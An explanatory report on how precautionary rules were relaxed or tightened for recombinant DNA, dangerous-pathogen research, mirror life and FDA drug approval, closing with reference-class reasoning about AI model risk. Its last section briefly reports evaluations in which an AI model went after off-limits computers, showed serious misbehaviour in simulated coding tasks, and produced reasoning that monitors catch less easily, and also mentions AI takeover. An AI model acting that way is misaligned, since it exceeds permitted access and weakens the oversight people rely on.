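The NIH intended to revise the guidelines often but included no procedure for doing so. Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months, yet they stayed practically frozen for two and a half years. By then the research had become a political issue. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills about it in 1977, and opponents sued the NIH. Before it could loosen the rules, the NIH held public hearings, assessed the environmental impact and published a 136-page proposal, which it mailed to more than 2,500 people.

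### How the NIH loosened the rules

The main revisions come from Talbot and from Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for the US Congress.

| Revision | What changed | How much research it affected |
|---|---|---|
| December 1978 (in force from January 1979) | Lower containment in general, and an exemption for the experiments that seemed safest | Certain classes of experiment became exempt |
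| January 1980 | Lower containment for many experiments with K-12; many researchers now had to notify only a local committee, not the NIH | About 80% of studies used K-12, but not all of them benefited |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for work with other host cells, and less paperwork | Mainly experiments that did not use K-12 |
| July 1981 | An exemption for K-12 and a few other hosts | About 80% of studies, if K-12 was still as popular as in 1980 |
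| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still compulsory for institutions with NIH funding | The experiments that were not exempt |

The 1978 revision also included a procedure for further changes. Anyone could propose a change, and the NIH would publish it for comment, discuss it at an open meeting and then decide. From then on, the NIH revised the rules about every three months. Much of the earlier delay had therefore come from having no agreed way to change the rules, as well as from disagreement about the risk.

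The NIH could have relaxed its rules further. In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the Berg letter, and Allan Campbell, another Asilomar participant, proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The advisory committee eventually voted 17 to 3 for a proposal by Susan Gottesman that kept the guidelines compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

The guidelines still exist. According to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026), every institution that receives NIH money for recombinant DNA research must comply with them. While the laboratory rules became looser, the NIH extended the guidelines to newer activities, including large-scale production, according to a chapter published by the National Academies.

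### Why the NIH relaxed them

The NIH first relaxed its rules mainly because experts had changed their view of E. coli K-12, not simply because nothing had gone wrong. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, they concluded that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease.

This conclusion relied heavily on existing knowledge. Laboratories had been growing K-12 since the 1920s. At Asilomar, two British scientists had presented evidence that it was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, and a working group had considered how unlikely it was to become dangerous. According to Fredrickson, the debate moved too fast to allow reflection on this. He also admitted that the molecular biologists who wrote the guidelines should have consulted more experts on infection. In 1977 The Harvard Crimson's *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain*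 argued that evolution and epidemiology already offered useful guidance on the hazards, although accumulated experience would eventually be more reliable.

The NIH also supported experiments designed to find the danger. The best known used polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily. Mark Israel, Hardy Chan, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the virus's complete DNA into weakened K-12 bacteria and gave the live bacteria to mice in food and by injection. The mice did not become infected, even though a gut bacterium carrying a tumour virus was close to the worst case people had feared.

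A negative result like this is convincing only if the test could have detected an infection. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) checked this in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* by giving mice the viral DNA without any bacteria. A typical infective dose by injection was between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram, so the test could detect infection from tiny amounts of viral DNA in the blood or tissues. Mice fed whole micrograms of the DNA did not become infected, which suggested that swallowing it was much less dangerous.

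Some mice in the polyoma experiments did become infected when researchers injected them with a bacteria-infecting virus carrying two copies of polyoma DNA joined end to end. In *Nature* in 1979, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon questioned whether the experiments had assessed all the risks. The experiments also tested only one mouse virus in one strain of bacteria, so they provide little evidence about toxin genes or other microbes.

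Precaution made these experiments harder to carry out. Time's *Doomsday* describes a sealed white trailer behind barbed wire at the NIH, where scientists planned to do "worst case" work with tumour viruses. Opponents went to court in May 1977 to block the study, and the government did not win the case until March 1978. The main polyoma results were published in 1979, after the first revision had taken effect, so they can hardly have been the main reason for it, but they supported the later revisions. Talbot says risk experiments provided part of the scientific support for the changes.

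In 1978, the absence of accidents was weak evidence that the research was safe. Researchers had only a few years of experience, much of it under strict containment that may have prevented accidents. The evidence grew stronger as the NIH lowered containment, because more experiments were then done in conditions where a dangerous organism could have escaped. By 1983, Talbot could cite millions of bacterial colonies carrying recombinant DNA, in thousands of laboratories, with no demonstrated hazard.

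Factors other than science also influenced the decision to relax the rules. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, a study of the rise and fall of these controls in the United States and Britain, the historian Wright (2016) rejects the idea that policy simply followed the facts, since much scientific uncertainty remained when governments removed the controls. Commercial interest was also growing. In June 1980, about a year before the NIH exempted K-12, the US Supreme Court ruled that companies could patent genetically engineered organisms. Commercial pressure may well explain why governments relaxed the rules so quickly, but the scientific case for exempting K-12 was still good.

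An AI developer that wants to relax a restriction could look for the same kinds of evidence. It might have a good reason to think that a model cannot do the feared harm, as the Falmouth experts had for K-12. Or it might run a test that finds no danger, provided the same test would detect danger in a model known to be dangerous.

### Watson and Berg on the alarm

James Watson, who discovered the structure of DNA with Francis Crick, signed the Berg letter in 1974. At Asilomar seven months later, he called for an end to the pause and opposed the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, immediately asked him what had changed. Watson voted against the final statement, and by the late 1970s he was saying publicly that the alarm had been a mistake because there was no evidence that the work was dangerous.

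Watson cared about laboratory safety. At a 1973 meeting on cancer viruses, a colleague suggested that five or ten deaths might be a small sacrifice for progress against cancer. Watson replied that he could not accept such deaths so easily, since the victims might have nothing to do with the research. He said the National Cancer Institute had to either pay for proper safety measures or declare the viruses harmless.

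He was right about the danger, as far as anyone can tell. In a March 1977 interview quoted in the magazine Distillations, Berg himself told the journalist Jim Lehrer that raising the alarm "in that time and place" was "the right thing to do", but that he did not know whether he would do it again.

By 1995 Berg was more confident. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) accept that the scientists who had seen no risk turned out to be right, and that researchers had done millions of experiments without incident. They defend the caution mainly for its effect on the public and the government. They argue that because scientists had been open about the risk, officials were willing to adopt rules that were strict at first but could loosen as knowledge grew, and Congress never passed a restrictive law.

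One objection is that Berg's letter helped create the public fear that the rules later calmed. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Fredrickson thought the scientists' decision had been honourable but had led to "dangerous overreaction and exploitation".

The outcome in Cambridge favours Berg, though. The city appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few additions, and the council agreed. This is decent evidence that the rules reassured people. It does not show that people would have needed reassurance if scientists had said nothing, but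 scientists probably could not have stayed silent, since Singer and a colleague had already published a letter about the possible hazards in 1973, on behalf of scientists at a conference.

Fredrickson argued that people judging Asilomar should ignore both the absence of harm since then and the huge benefits of the research, because nobody at the conference could have known about either. By that standard, Watson cannot use the later safety record to show that the alarm was wrong. The standard also weakens Berg and Singer's argument, which relies on how well the public debate turned out.

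### Why caution returned for dangerous viruses

By 1995, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, according to Berg and Singer. Since then, governments and scientists have become more cautious about research that makes dangerous germs more dangerous, which is a small part of biology.

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people do. H5N1 rarely spreads between people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such work, which they extended to about a year.

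The US government imposed the next pause in October 2014, when it stopped funding experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. That summer, dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have come into contact with live anthrax, and workers had found forgotten vials of smallpox at the NIH. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals.

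In May 2024 the White House published a policy that covered many more germs and was due to take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025, the day before it took effect, President Donald Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a stricter policy was ready. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but they missed the September 2025 deadline.

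K-12's safety record was of little use in these debates. Experts thought that adding a gene could not make this laboratory strain dangerous, but H5N1 was already deadly, and researchers were deliberately giving it the ability to spread, which it had lacked. The polyoma experiments tested for danger in mice and mostly found none, whereas the ferret experiments did find danger.

Accidents had also happened in laboratories. The SARS virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing after the 2003 epidemic had ended, and in Beijing it spread to other people. The Covid-19 pandemic then showed how much harm a new virus could do, and the dispute over whether it came from a laboratory made many people less willing to trust researchers' assurances.

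Far fewer laboratories do this work, so a safety record builds up more slowly. If a million independent experiments cause no harm, and someone would have noticed any harm, we can be about 95% confident that the risk is below three in a million per experiment. Ten laboratories working for ten years without harm would only rule out a yearly risk above about 3% per laboratory. A 3% risk is far too high if an accident could start a pandemic.

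The NIH could therefore reasonably relax the rules for K-12 while the government later tightened them for flu.

### Mirror-image bacteria

People worried about other technologies often look to Asilomar for guidance. *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined the meeting for lessons about later risks, especially from AI. In biology, the closest recent parallel is a proposal not to build mirror-image bacteria.

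Many molecules in living things come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA uses right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Nobody can build one yet, and in 2024 experts thought it would take at least another decade.

In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria. They feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would fail to recognize many of the bacteria's molecules, and that the viruses and other predators that keep natural bacteria in check could not attack them. Mirror bacteria might then spread widely and cause deadly infections. The scientists asked funders not to support such attempts unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would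 not be extraordinarily dangerous. Adamala had worked towards making mirror cells before changing her mind, much as Berg had planned to put tumour-virus genes into *E. coli*.

In February 2025, scientists, policy experts and others met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference and discussed mirror life, among other subjects. Its risks were the topic of a conference at the Pasteur Institute in Paris that June. Asilomar is a helpful precedent for researchers who want to raise a concern before anyone has been hurt and many careers and companies depend on the work.

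The recombinant DNA case is a less helpful guide to what should happen next. Berg's group asked for a pause until scientists could assess the danger or learn to contain it, and the Asilomar participants let most experiments resume within a year because they trusted containment. Adamala and colleagues doubt that containment would be reliable enough for mirror bacteria, and they set no date for lifting the restriction.

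Researchers also cannot repeat the polyoma experiments with a mirror bacterium, because they would first have to build the organism they fear. They can still test parts of the argument safely, for example by checking how immune cells respond to mirror-image proteins, which cannot reproduce.

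## Drug approval: one alarm and a rule for every later drug

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell. Two of its cautious decisions led to rules for later drugs. In 1960 an FDA reviewer refused to clear the sedative thalidomide, and in 2008 doubts about one diabetes drug led the agency to ask for heart data on all new diabetes drugs. Both decisions are easier to judge than the pause on recombinant DNA research, because some people took the drugs while similar people did not.

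### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal patented thalidomide in 1954 and sold it over the counter as a sedative that supposedly had no side effects. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The drug's American licensee, Richardson-Merrell, applied to the FDA for approval in September 1960, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The application went to Kelsey, a pharmacologist in her first month at the agency.

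Companies had needed to test drugs for safety since 1938, but Kelsey recalled in The Independent that they could start selling a drug if the FDA had no objection within 60 days, or forgot to raise one. She found Merrell's safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time.

Kelsey's first specific worry about thalidomide was nerve damage, which a British doctor had reported in patients. She asked only later whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* recounts that she did not know what was happening in Europe, where a Grünenthal employee had given samples to his pregnant wife and their daughter was born without ears in 1956.

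In late 1961, doctors linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and Merrell then withdrew its application. The drug had harmed more than 2,500 babies in Germany but only 17 in the United States, by WETA's count.

Few precautionary decisions have such a clear counterfactual. At West Germany's rate, the United States, with more than three times the population, would have had about 8,000 cases. That estimate is probably too high, because American sales would have started years later than German sales and ended at about the same time. But even a tenth of it would be far more than the actual 17.

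Thalidomide still reached American patients because the FDA had little control over experimental drugs. Merrell had been giving it to doctors to try on patients, and about 20,000 Americans had taken it by 1962, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

The comparison shows that Kelsey's refusal prevented a great deal of harm, but not that she foresaw it. Her decision would have been just as reasonable if thalidomide had been safe in pregnancy, though people might have remembered her as an obstructive official.

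### Why the 1962 law required proof that drugs work

Congress was already considering a drug law when the thalidomide story broke. Senator Estes Kefauver, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, focused on high prices. The FDA had helped draft a reform bill, but the bill was struggling, according to the magazine Asterisk, until The Washington Post published an article about Kelsey in July 1962. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August and signed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments in October, after Congress passed them unanimously.

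Parts of the law dealt with weaknesses that thalidomide had exposed. Companies now needed the FDA's approval to sell a drug, and could no longer sell one just because the agency had missed a deadline. The agency now had 180 days to decide. The law also tightened control over experimental drugs and made companies report side effects.

But the law is best known for requiring companies to prove that their drugs work. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, so that requirement would not have kept it off the market.

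One reason for the requirement is that Kefauver's campaign was partly against high prices for drugs of doubtful value. Another is that, as an FDA history puts it, "no drug is truly safe unless it is also effective". Every drug has some risk, and a useless drug has no benefit to justify it. This is a good argument, but thalidomide doesn't support it. The alarm seems to have determined when Congress acted more than what it decided.

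The law also required the FDA to review whether drugs it had cleared as safe between 1938 and 1962 were effective, and the agency eventually judged about a thousand of them ineffective.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs each year and had cost patients more than it saved them. But the number had started to fall before 1962, so it is hard to say how much of the decline the law caused.

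### How the case shaped the FDA's reputation

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the FDA's power over a rich industry comes mainly from its reputation for competence and vigilance. He called Kelsey's refusal "the most vivid event in building this reputation" in the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010).

Carpenter discusses thalidomide and "phased experiment" in the same chapter. From 1963, FDA rules divided the testing of new drugs into phases, usually starting with a few healthy volunteers and ending with large trials in patients. Testing in phases, like releasing an AI model in stages, limits how many people a hidden danger can hurt before someone notices it.

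Carpenter sees the FDA's reputation as both a source of power and a constraint. Approving the next thalidomide would badly damage the agency, while the harm from delaying a good drug mostly goes unseen. One famous success can therefore make later reviewers more cautious than the evidence warrants. The main exception came in the 1980s, when AIDS patients knew which drugs they were waiting for and protested until the FDA sped up access.

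*Drug Kingpin*, the Issues in Science and Technology review of the book, praises its historical scholarship but finds it less useful for understanding what motivates regulators. Reputation is a flexible explanation, since it can account for both slow and fast reviews. But it fits the thalidomide case well, because Kelsey's refusal changed how the public saw the FDA before Congress gave the agency new powers.

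### The alarm over rosiglitazone

Type 2 diabetes raises blood glucose. For decades, the FDA approved drugs for it if they lowered glucose and seemed safe in fairly short trials. Lowering glucose protects the eyes, kidneys and nerves. But more than 65% of deaths among people with diabetes have cardiovascular causes, such as heart attacks and strokes, and in 2008 no approved diabetes drug had been shown to reduce cardiovascular risk, according to Healio's *FDA releases new recommendations for evaluating CV risk in drugs* (2008).

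A drug could lower glucose while damaging the heart. In a background document for its advisers, the FDA (2018) listed several earlier scares. In a 1970 study, patients who took tolbutamide died of cardiovascular causes about two and a half times as often as those treated with diet alone. In trials of muraglitazar, which never reached the market, 35 of 2,374 patients on the drug died or had a heart attack or stroke, versus 9 of 1,351 in the comparison groups.

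Rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, had been on the market since 1999. The cardiologist Steven Nissen noticed that cardiovascular problems in its trials "trended in the wrong direction", he recalls in *How a New Understanding of Drug or Drug Class Pharmacology*. He could investigate because a legal settlement required the company to disclose the results of all its trials, including those of rosiglitazone. New York's attorney general had sued it for not publishing unfavourable trials of an antidepressant.

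Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction*, combined 42 trials, with 86 heart attacks among 15,560 patients who took rosiglitazone and 72 among 12,283 who did not. Rosiglitazone patients therefore had slightly fewer heart attacks per person overall, but these totals are misleading because the trials differed in length and in the share of patients they gave rosiglitazone. One large trial, for example, had about twice as many comparison patients as rosiglitazone patients, which added heart attacks to the comparison total. Nissen and Wolski instead compared patients within each trial before combining the results, and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher with rosiglitazone.

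The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 1.03 to 1.98, or an increase of 3% to 98%. Nissen and Wolski acknowledged that the number of heart attacks was small enough that reclassifying a few could affect the result, and that most of the trials had no central check on the diagnoses.

In July 2007, FDA advisers voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone increased the risk, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of this class of drugs. Medical Xpress (2010) reported that an updated analysis of 56 trials found a 28% to 39% increase in heart attacks but no increase in cardiovascular deaths. The FDA restricted the drug in 2010 and decided to lift most of the restrictions in 2013, after experts rechecked a large trial called RECORD.

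*Narrative review of data supporting alternate first-line therapies over metformin* says that the 2007 findings were "ultimately refuted in 2013", which is too strong. RECORD's original estimate for heart attacks was a 14% increase, with an interval from a 20% decrease to a 63% increase. That range includes both no effect and the 43% increase that Nissen and Wolski found. An earlier re-analysis, *Rosiglitazone*, had said that a trial would need to be extremely large to settle the question.

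### The limits of 1.8 and 1.3

In December 2008 the FDA responded with a guidance document, *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), which covered every new drug for type 2 diabetes, even those that showed no sign of harming the heart. Guidance is formally only a recommendation, but companies could hardly ignore it because they needed the FDA's approval. A 2007 law also let the agency require further trials after approval.

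The guidance concerned the risk ratio, the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths among people taking the drug divided by the rate in a comparison group. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The FDA set limits on the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, so companies had to rule out a large increase in risk, not just fail to find one.

- If the upper end was 1.8 or more, the company needed more data before applying for approval.
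- If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug, but the company would generally have to run another trial to bring the upper end below 1.3.
- If it was below 1.3, the company generally didn't need another cardiovascular trial.

When events are rare and the groups are equally large, the upper end is roughly the risk ratio multiplied by exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b)), where a and b are the numbers of events in the two groups. With 50 events in each group, the risk ratio is 1, the square root is 0.2, and the upper end is 1.48. The table shows this calculation for four imaginary trials.

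| Events with the drug | Events without it | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Result under the 2008 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.54 to 1.86 | More data needed before approval |
| 50 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.68 to 1.48 | Approval possible, with another trial afterwards |
| 400 | 400 | 1.0 | 0.87 to 1.15 | Approval possible, with no further heart trial |
| 300 | 200 | 1.5 | 1.25 to 1.79 | Within the 1.8 limit, but not reassuring |

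The drug looks equally harmless in the first three trials, which differ only in the amount of data. In the fourth, the upper end of the interval is just under 1.8, but the whole interval is above 1, so the drug probably causes harm. The FDA anticipated this and wrote that an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end was below 1.8. Rosiglitazone's upper end of 1.98 would have failed the first limit.

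By the same arithmetic, a trial of a harmless drug needs about 122 events for a 90% chance of meeting the 1.8 limit and about 611 for the 1.3 limit. SUSTAIN-6, a trial of semaglutide before its approval, was designed to continue until at least 122 events had occurred. Companies had previously collected far less data. The FDA counted 40 and 38 cardiovascular events when it reviewed the original applications for saxagliptin and liraglutide. Later trials of the two drugs recorded 1,222 and 1,302.

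The two limits were a compromise between speed and certainty. Patients could get a promising drug before the largest trial was finished, but a drug that raised their risk by 30% might be on sale for years before anyone found out.

### What the trials found

In three of the best-known trials, patients took either the new drug or a placebo on top of their usual treatment. The main outcome in each was a cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke.

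| Trial | Drug | Patients | Main outcome, drug and placebo | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVOR-TIMI 53 (2013) | Saxagliptin | 16,492 | 7.3% and 7.2% | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.12) |
| EMPA-REG OUTCOME (2015) | Empagliflozin | 7,020 | 10.5% and 12.1% | 0.86 (0.74 to 0.99) |
| LEADER (2016) | Liraglutide | 9,340 | 13.0% and 14.9% | 0.87 (0.78 to 0.97) |

A hazard ratio is a risk ratio that also accounts for when events happen. All three drugs were well under the 1.3 limit.

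*Saxagliptin and cardiovascular outcomes in patients with type 2 diabetes* reported similar numbers of main-outcome events in the two groups, 613 with the drug and 609 with the placebo. But 289 saxagliptin patients were hospitalized for heart failure, compared with 228 in the placebo group, an increase of 27% (confidence interval 7% to 51%). Heart failure was not part of the main outcome, so a drug could meet the FDA's limit while causing more of it. *Heart failure, saxagliptin, and diabetes mellitus* explains that the researchers noticed the increase because they had planned to record heart failure as a secondary outcome.

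When a trial measures many outcomes, some will differ between groups by chance. But a trial of alogliptin, a similar drug, found an increase in heart failure of about the same size, though it was not statistically significant. This makes chance a less likely explanation for the saxagliptin result.

The other two trials found benefits that the guidance did not require. In EMPA-REG OUTCOME, 3.7% of patients taking empagliflozin died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 5.9% in the placebo group. That is about one fewer death for every 45 people treated for roughly three years. In LEADER, liraglutide reduced cardiovascular deaths from 6.0% to 4.7%. The FDA later approved both drugs for reducing cardiovascular risk as well as lowering glucose.

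A smaller or shorter trial would probably have missed LEADER's result. With only 122 events, the interval around a 13% reduction would have run from about 0.61 to 1.24, which would not have ruled out a moderate increase in risk. Diabetes trials had typically lasted three to six months, but LEADER's two groups took 12 to 18 months to diverge, according to *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists*, a review of liraglutide's drug class.

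### Why the FDA withdrew the guidance

By October 2018, companies had completed these trials for eight drugs, and none had increased the risk of the main outcome. This alone was not overwhelming evidence that later drugs would be safe. Even if 30% of new diabetes drugs were harmful, eight independent ones would all be safe about 6% of the time. The eight drugs also came from only three classes, so they were not fully independent.

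The FDA asked a committee of outside experts whether companies should still have to rule out excess risk for every new drug, even without a warning sign. According to the FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019), ten members said yes and nine said no. Most wanted to replace the two limits with something simpler, and many liked a single limit before approval, such as 1.5. They also thought the trials did not focus enough on heart failure and kidney disease.

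Nobody knew exactly how the drugs affected the heart, so most members did not want to assume that one drug was safe for the heart just because others in its class were. US rules for many medical devices are more permissive, and a company can often sell a new device by showing that it resembles an older one.

In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and published a draft replacement, the FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). It gave the trial results as its main reason and noted the committee's view that further trials should depend on signs of risk. The draft drops both numerical limits and instead asks for a minimum amount of experience with each drug before approval:

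- at least 4,000 patient-years in the final phase of trials (one patient-year is one person taking the drug for a year)
- at least 1,500 patients who took it for a year and 500 who took it for two
- at least 600 patients with cardiovascular disease, 600 over the age of 65, and 500 with moderate to severe kidney disease.

These numbers are large enough to detect a big increase in risk, but not a modest one. If 1% of patients had a cardiovascular event each year, 4,000 patient-years would produce 40 events. If an equally large comparison group also had 40 events, the upper end of the interval would be about 1.55, which would have met the old 1.8 limit but not the 1.3 limit. The FDA has in effect kept something like the 1.8 test for all drugs and reserved the 1.3 test for drugs that give cause for concern.

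The replacement was still a draft in May 2026, when the FDA's website labelled it "Not for implementation". The FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), which lists the new and revised drafts planned for the year, did not include a new version. The old guidance has been gone for more than six years, and no final guidance has replaced it.

### Was the rule worth its cost?

Critics can fairly call the 2008 guidance an expensive response to a weak signal. The rosiglitazone finding rested on 158 heart attacks and barely reached statistical significance, and the FDA later lifted most of its restrictions on the drug. Yet companies had to study the heart risks of every new diabetes drug, including ones that worked in completely different ways. Together, the three trials above enrolled nearly 33,000 people, and trials of this size can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which could have gone into other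 research. Some diabetes patients and advocacy groups asked the FDA to relax its requirements for pre-approval heart studies, according to Pink Sheet's *Diabetes Endpoints, CV Requirements Get Special Handling At FDA-Patient Meeting*.

Supporters reply that the rule produced knowledge nobody would otherwise have paid for. Before the rule, a company could sell a diabetes drug by showing that it lowered glucose, and a large heart trial might only have given doctors a reason to stop prescribing it. The committee called the guidance "incredibly impactful" for the safety data it produced and for drawing doctors' attention to cardiovascular benefits. The American College of Cardiology's *2020 FDA Guidance for Diabetes Drug Development* (2021) describes the heart and kidney benefits as the trials' most remarkable discovery.

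The FDA was looking for harm and mostly did not find it, so those benefits were partly luck and don't show that the original fear was justified. But there were reasons for the rule in 2008 besides rosiglitazone. Millions of people take these drugs for decades, heart disease is their most common cause of death, and tolbutamide and muraglitazar had raised similar concerns. A few large trials were a sensible way to investigate those concerns. The case for repeating them with every new drug was weaker, and it weakened further as clean results accumulated.

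The rule may also have achieved more than the clean results show. A company that saw a worrying trend in early trials had a strong reason to abandon the drug before paying for a large trial. Nissen and Wolski noted that companies commonly did not publish safety findings for failed drugs, so outsiders can't easily tell how often companies abandoned drugs for this reason.

### What made it possible to review the rule

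The FDA had set numerical limits, so everyone could see that all eight drugs met them. If it had only asked companies to show that their drugs were "safe for the heart", the committee would have had to argue about what each trial proved.

Companies also had to collect the data even when they expected unfavorable results. Without that obligation, the public record might have consisted mainly of trials that companies expected to go well. Nissen and Wolski could study rosiglitazone only because of a lawsuit over a different drug.

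Finally, the FDA could withdraw the guidance without an act of Congress. It consulted experts in public, announced the change in the Federal Register and invited comments. The 1962 requirement that drugs be effective is much harder to undo because it is part of a law, and only Congress can change that.

AI companies' safety frameworks also set limits, which companies can revise even more easily. But these limits mostly concern what a model can do in tests, not how much harm its release causes. Developers usually decide for themselves what to measure after release and what to publish, and they have no placebo group. A developer with a long waiting list could partly make up for this by choosing at random who gets a model first, then comparing those users with the ones still waiting. This would measure the model's benefits better than its harms, because the victims of misuse are often people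 who never applied to use it.

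## Reference classes: which earlier model a new one is compared with

When a developer releases a model, nobody has yet seen how it behaves in public use. The developer has its own test results and the record of earlier models. To use that record, it must decide which earlier models the new one resembles, and that choice can greatly change its estimate of the risk.

### One case, many classes

The logician John Venn gave an example of the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, a nineteenth-century book on probability. Suppose that living in Madeira is bad for nine out of ten English people but good for nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. Both figures apply to him, yet they lead to opposite advice.

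The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this ambiguity the problem of the reference class in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). A case belongs to many classes, and each class can have a different record. Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For Smith, that would be English people with tuberculosis, if such statistics existed.

Suppose an AI model is small, passes a difficult hacking test, runs only on its developer's computers, and has refusal training and monitoring. The table gives an invented record for each class the model belongs to.

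| Feature used for the comparison | Earlier models with that feature | Serious incidents within a year | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size: under 10 billion parameters | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Ability: passes the hacking test | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Access: hosted only | 120 | 6 | 5% |
| Safeguards: refusal training and monitoring | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| All four features | 1 | 0 | Almost no information |

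The highest estimate for this one model is 60 times the lowest. Reichenbach's advice doesn't help much, because only one earlier model shares all four features. The ten models that pass the hacking test are also a small sample, so the true rate for that class could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The estimate based on small models is the most precise but probably the least relevant.

In the safeguards row, models with safeguards had twice the incident rate of hosted models in general, probably because developers put the most safeguards on the models that worry them most. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that safeguards cause incidents.

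In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that the problem arises for people who define probability as a degree of belief and require beliefs to fit the evidence, as well as for those who, like Reichenbach, define it as a frequency. Hájek's response is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. The risk is 0.5% given that the model is small and 30% given that it passes the hacking test, and these statements do not contradict each other. But the developer still has to decide which of them to act on.

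A developer can sensibly choose the comparison by asking what would cause the harm. A model can break into a company's network because it can find and exploit flaws, and its parameter count matters only as far as it affects that ability. The developer should therefore usually compare models by ability first, then adjust for access and safeguards. This takes judgement, as in Schauer's legal cases, where people decide which similarities matter. A company with a product to sell also has a reason to prefer the class with no record of harm.

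### Comparing models by size

In the years after GPT-2, people commonly compared models by size, partly because developers often published it. EleutherAI, the volunteer group that set out to build an open model like GPT-3, used this comparison to defend its project. Because GPT-3 already existed and no malicious AI had taken over, the group was "quite confident that models of this scale are not world-endingly dangerous." It argued that safety researchers could therefore study such models before truly dangerous ones arrived. Researchers needed a model's weights to examine its inner workings, and OpenAI had not published GPT-3's.

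The group also ruled out releasing a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. A quadrillion parameters is more than 5,000 times as many as GPT-3 has, and the group gave no rule for the wide range of sizes in between.

The argument is reasonable when applied to AI takeover. A year or two without one is good evidence that GPT-3 could not take over the world, since people would have noticed. That period is much weaker evidence about spam or propaganda, because OpenAI had offered GPT-3 only through an API and reviewed its customers. EleutherAI was proposing to publish the weights of a model of similar size, so its model belonged to a different reference class in terms of access.

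EleutherAI had a separate answer to the worry about misuse. It thought OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 by publishing the paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model was to build. It also guessed that the most dangerous 1% of actors would cause more than 99% of the harm. If those actors can afford to train their own models, withholding the weights mainly affects everyone else. But as Zelikman had pointed out about GPT-2, those others include abusers who could not build their own model.

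Size has since become a poor guide to ability. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, has about a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, but it scores about 67% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which GPT-3 scored 44%. Meta trained it on roughly 50 times as much text, so training it took about twice as much computing power. Parameter count and training compute are both common measures of scale, so a safety record for "models of this scale" could include Llama 3 8B or leave it out, depending on which measure is used.

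### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Developers now more often compare a new model with their own previous one. While preparing to release GPT-6 Astra after a delay on safety grounds, OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and *Safety overview* (2026).

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Which looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused in tests that try to bypass cyber safeguards | 59% | 91.5% | Astra |
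| Tests in which the model went after off-limits computers | 56% | None | Astra |
| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | – | About half as many as Sol | Astra |
| Hacking ability | Below "Critical" | "Critical", the first OpenAI model at that level | Sol |
| How easily monitors can catch misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning | – | Lower than for Sol | Sol |

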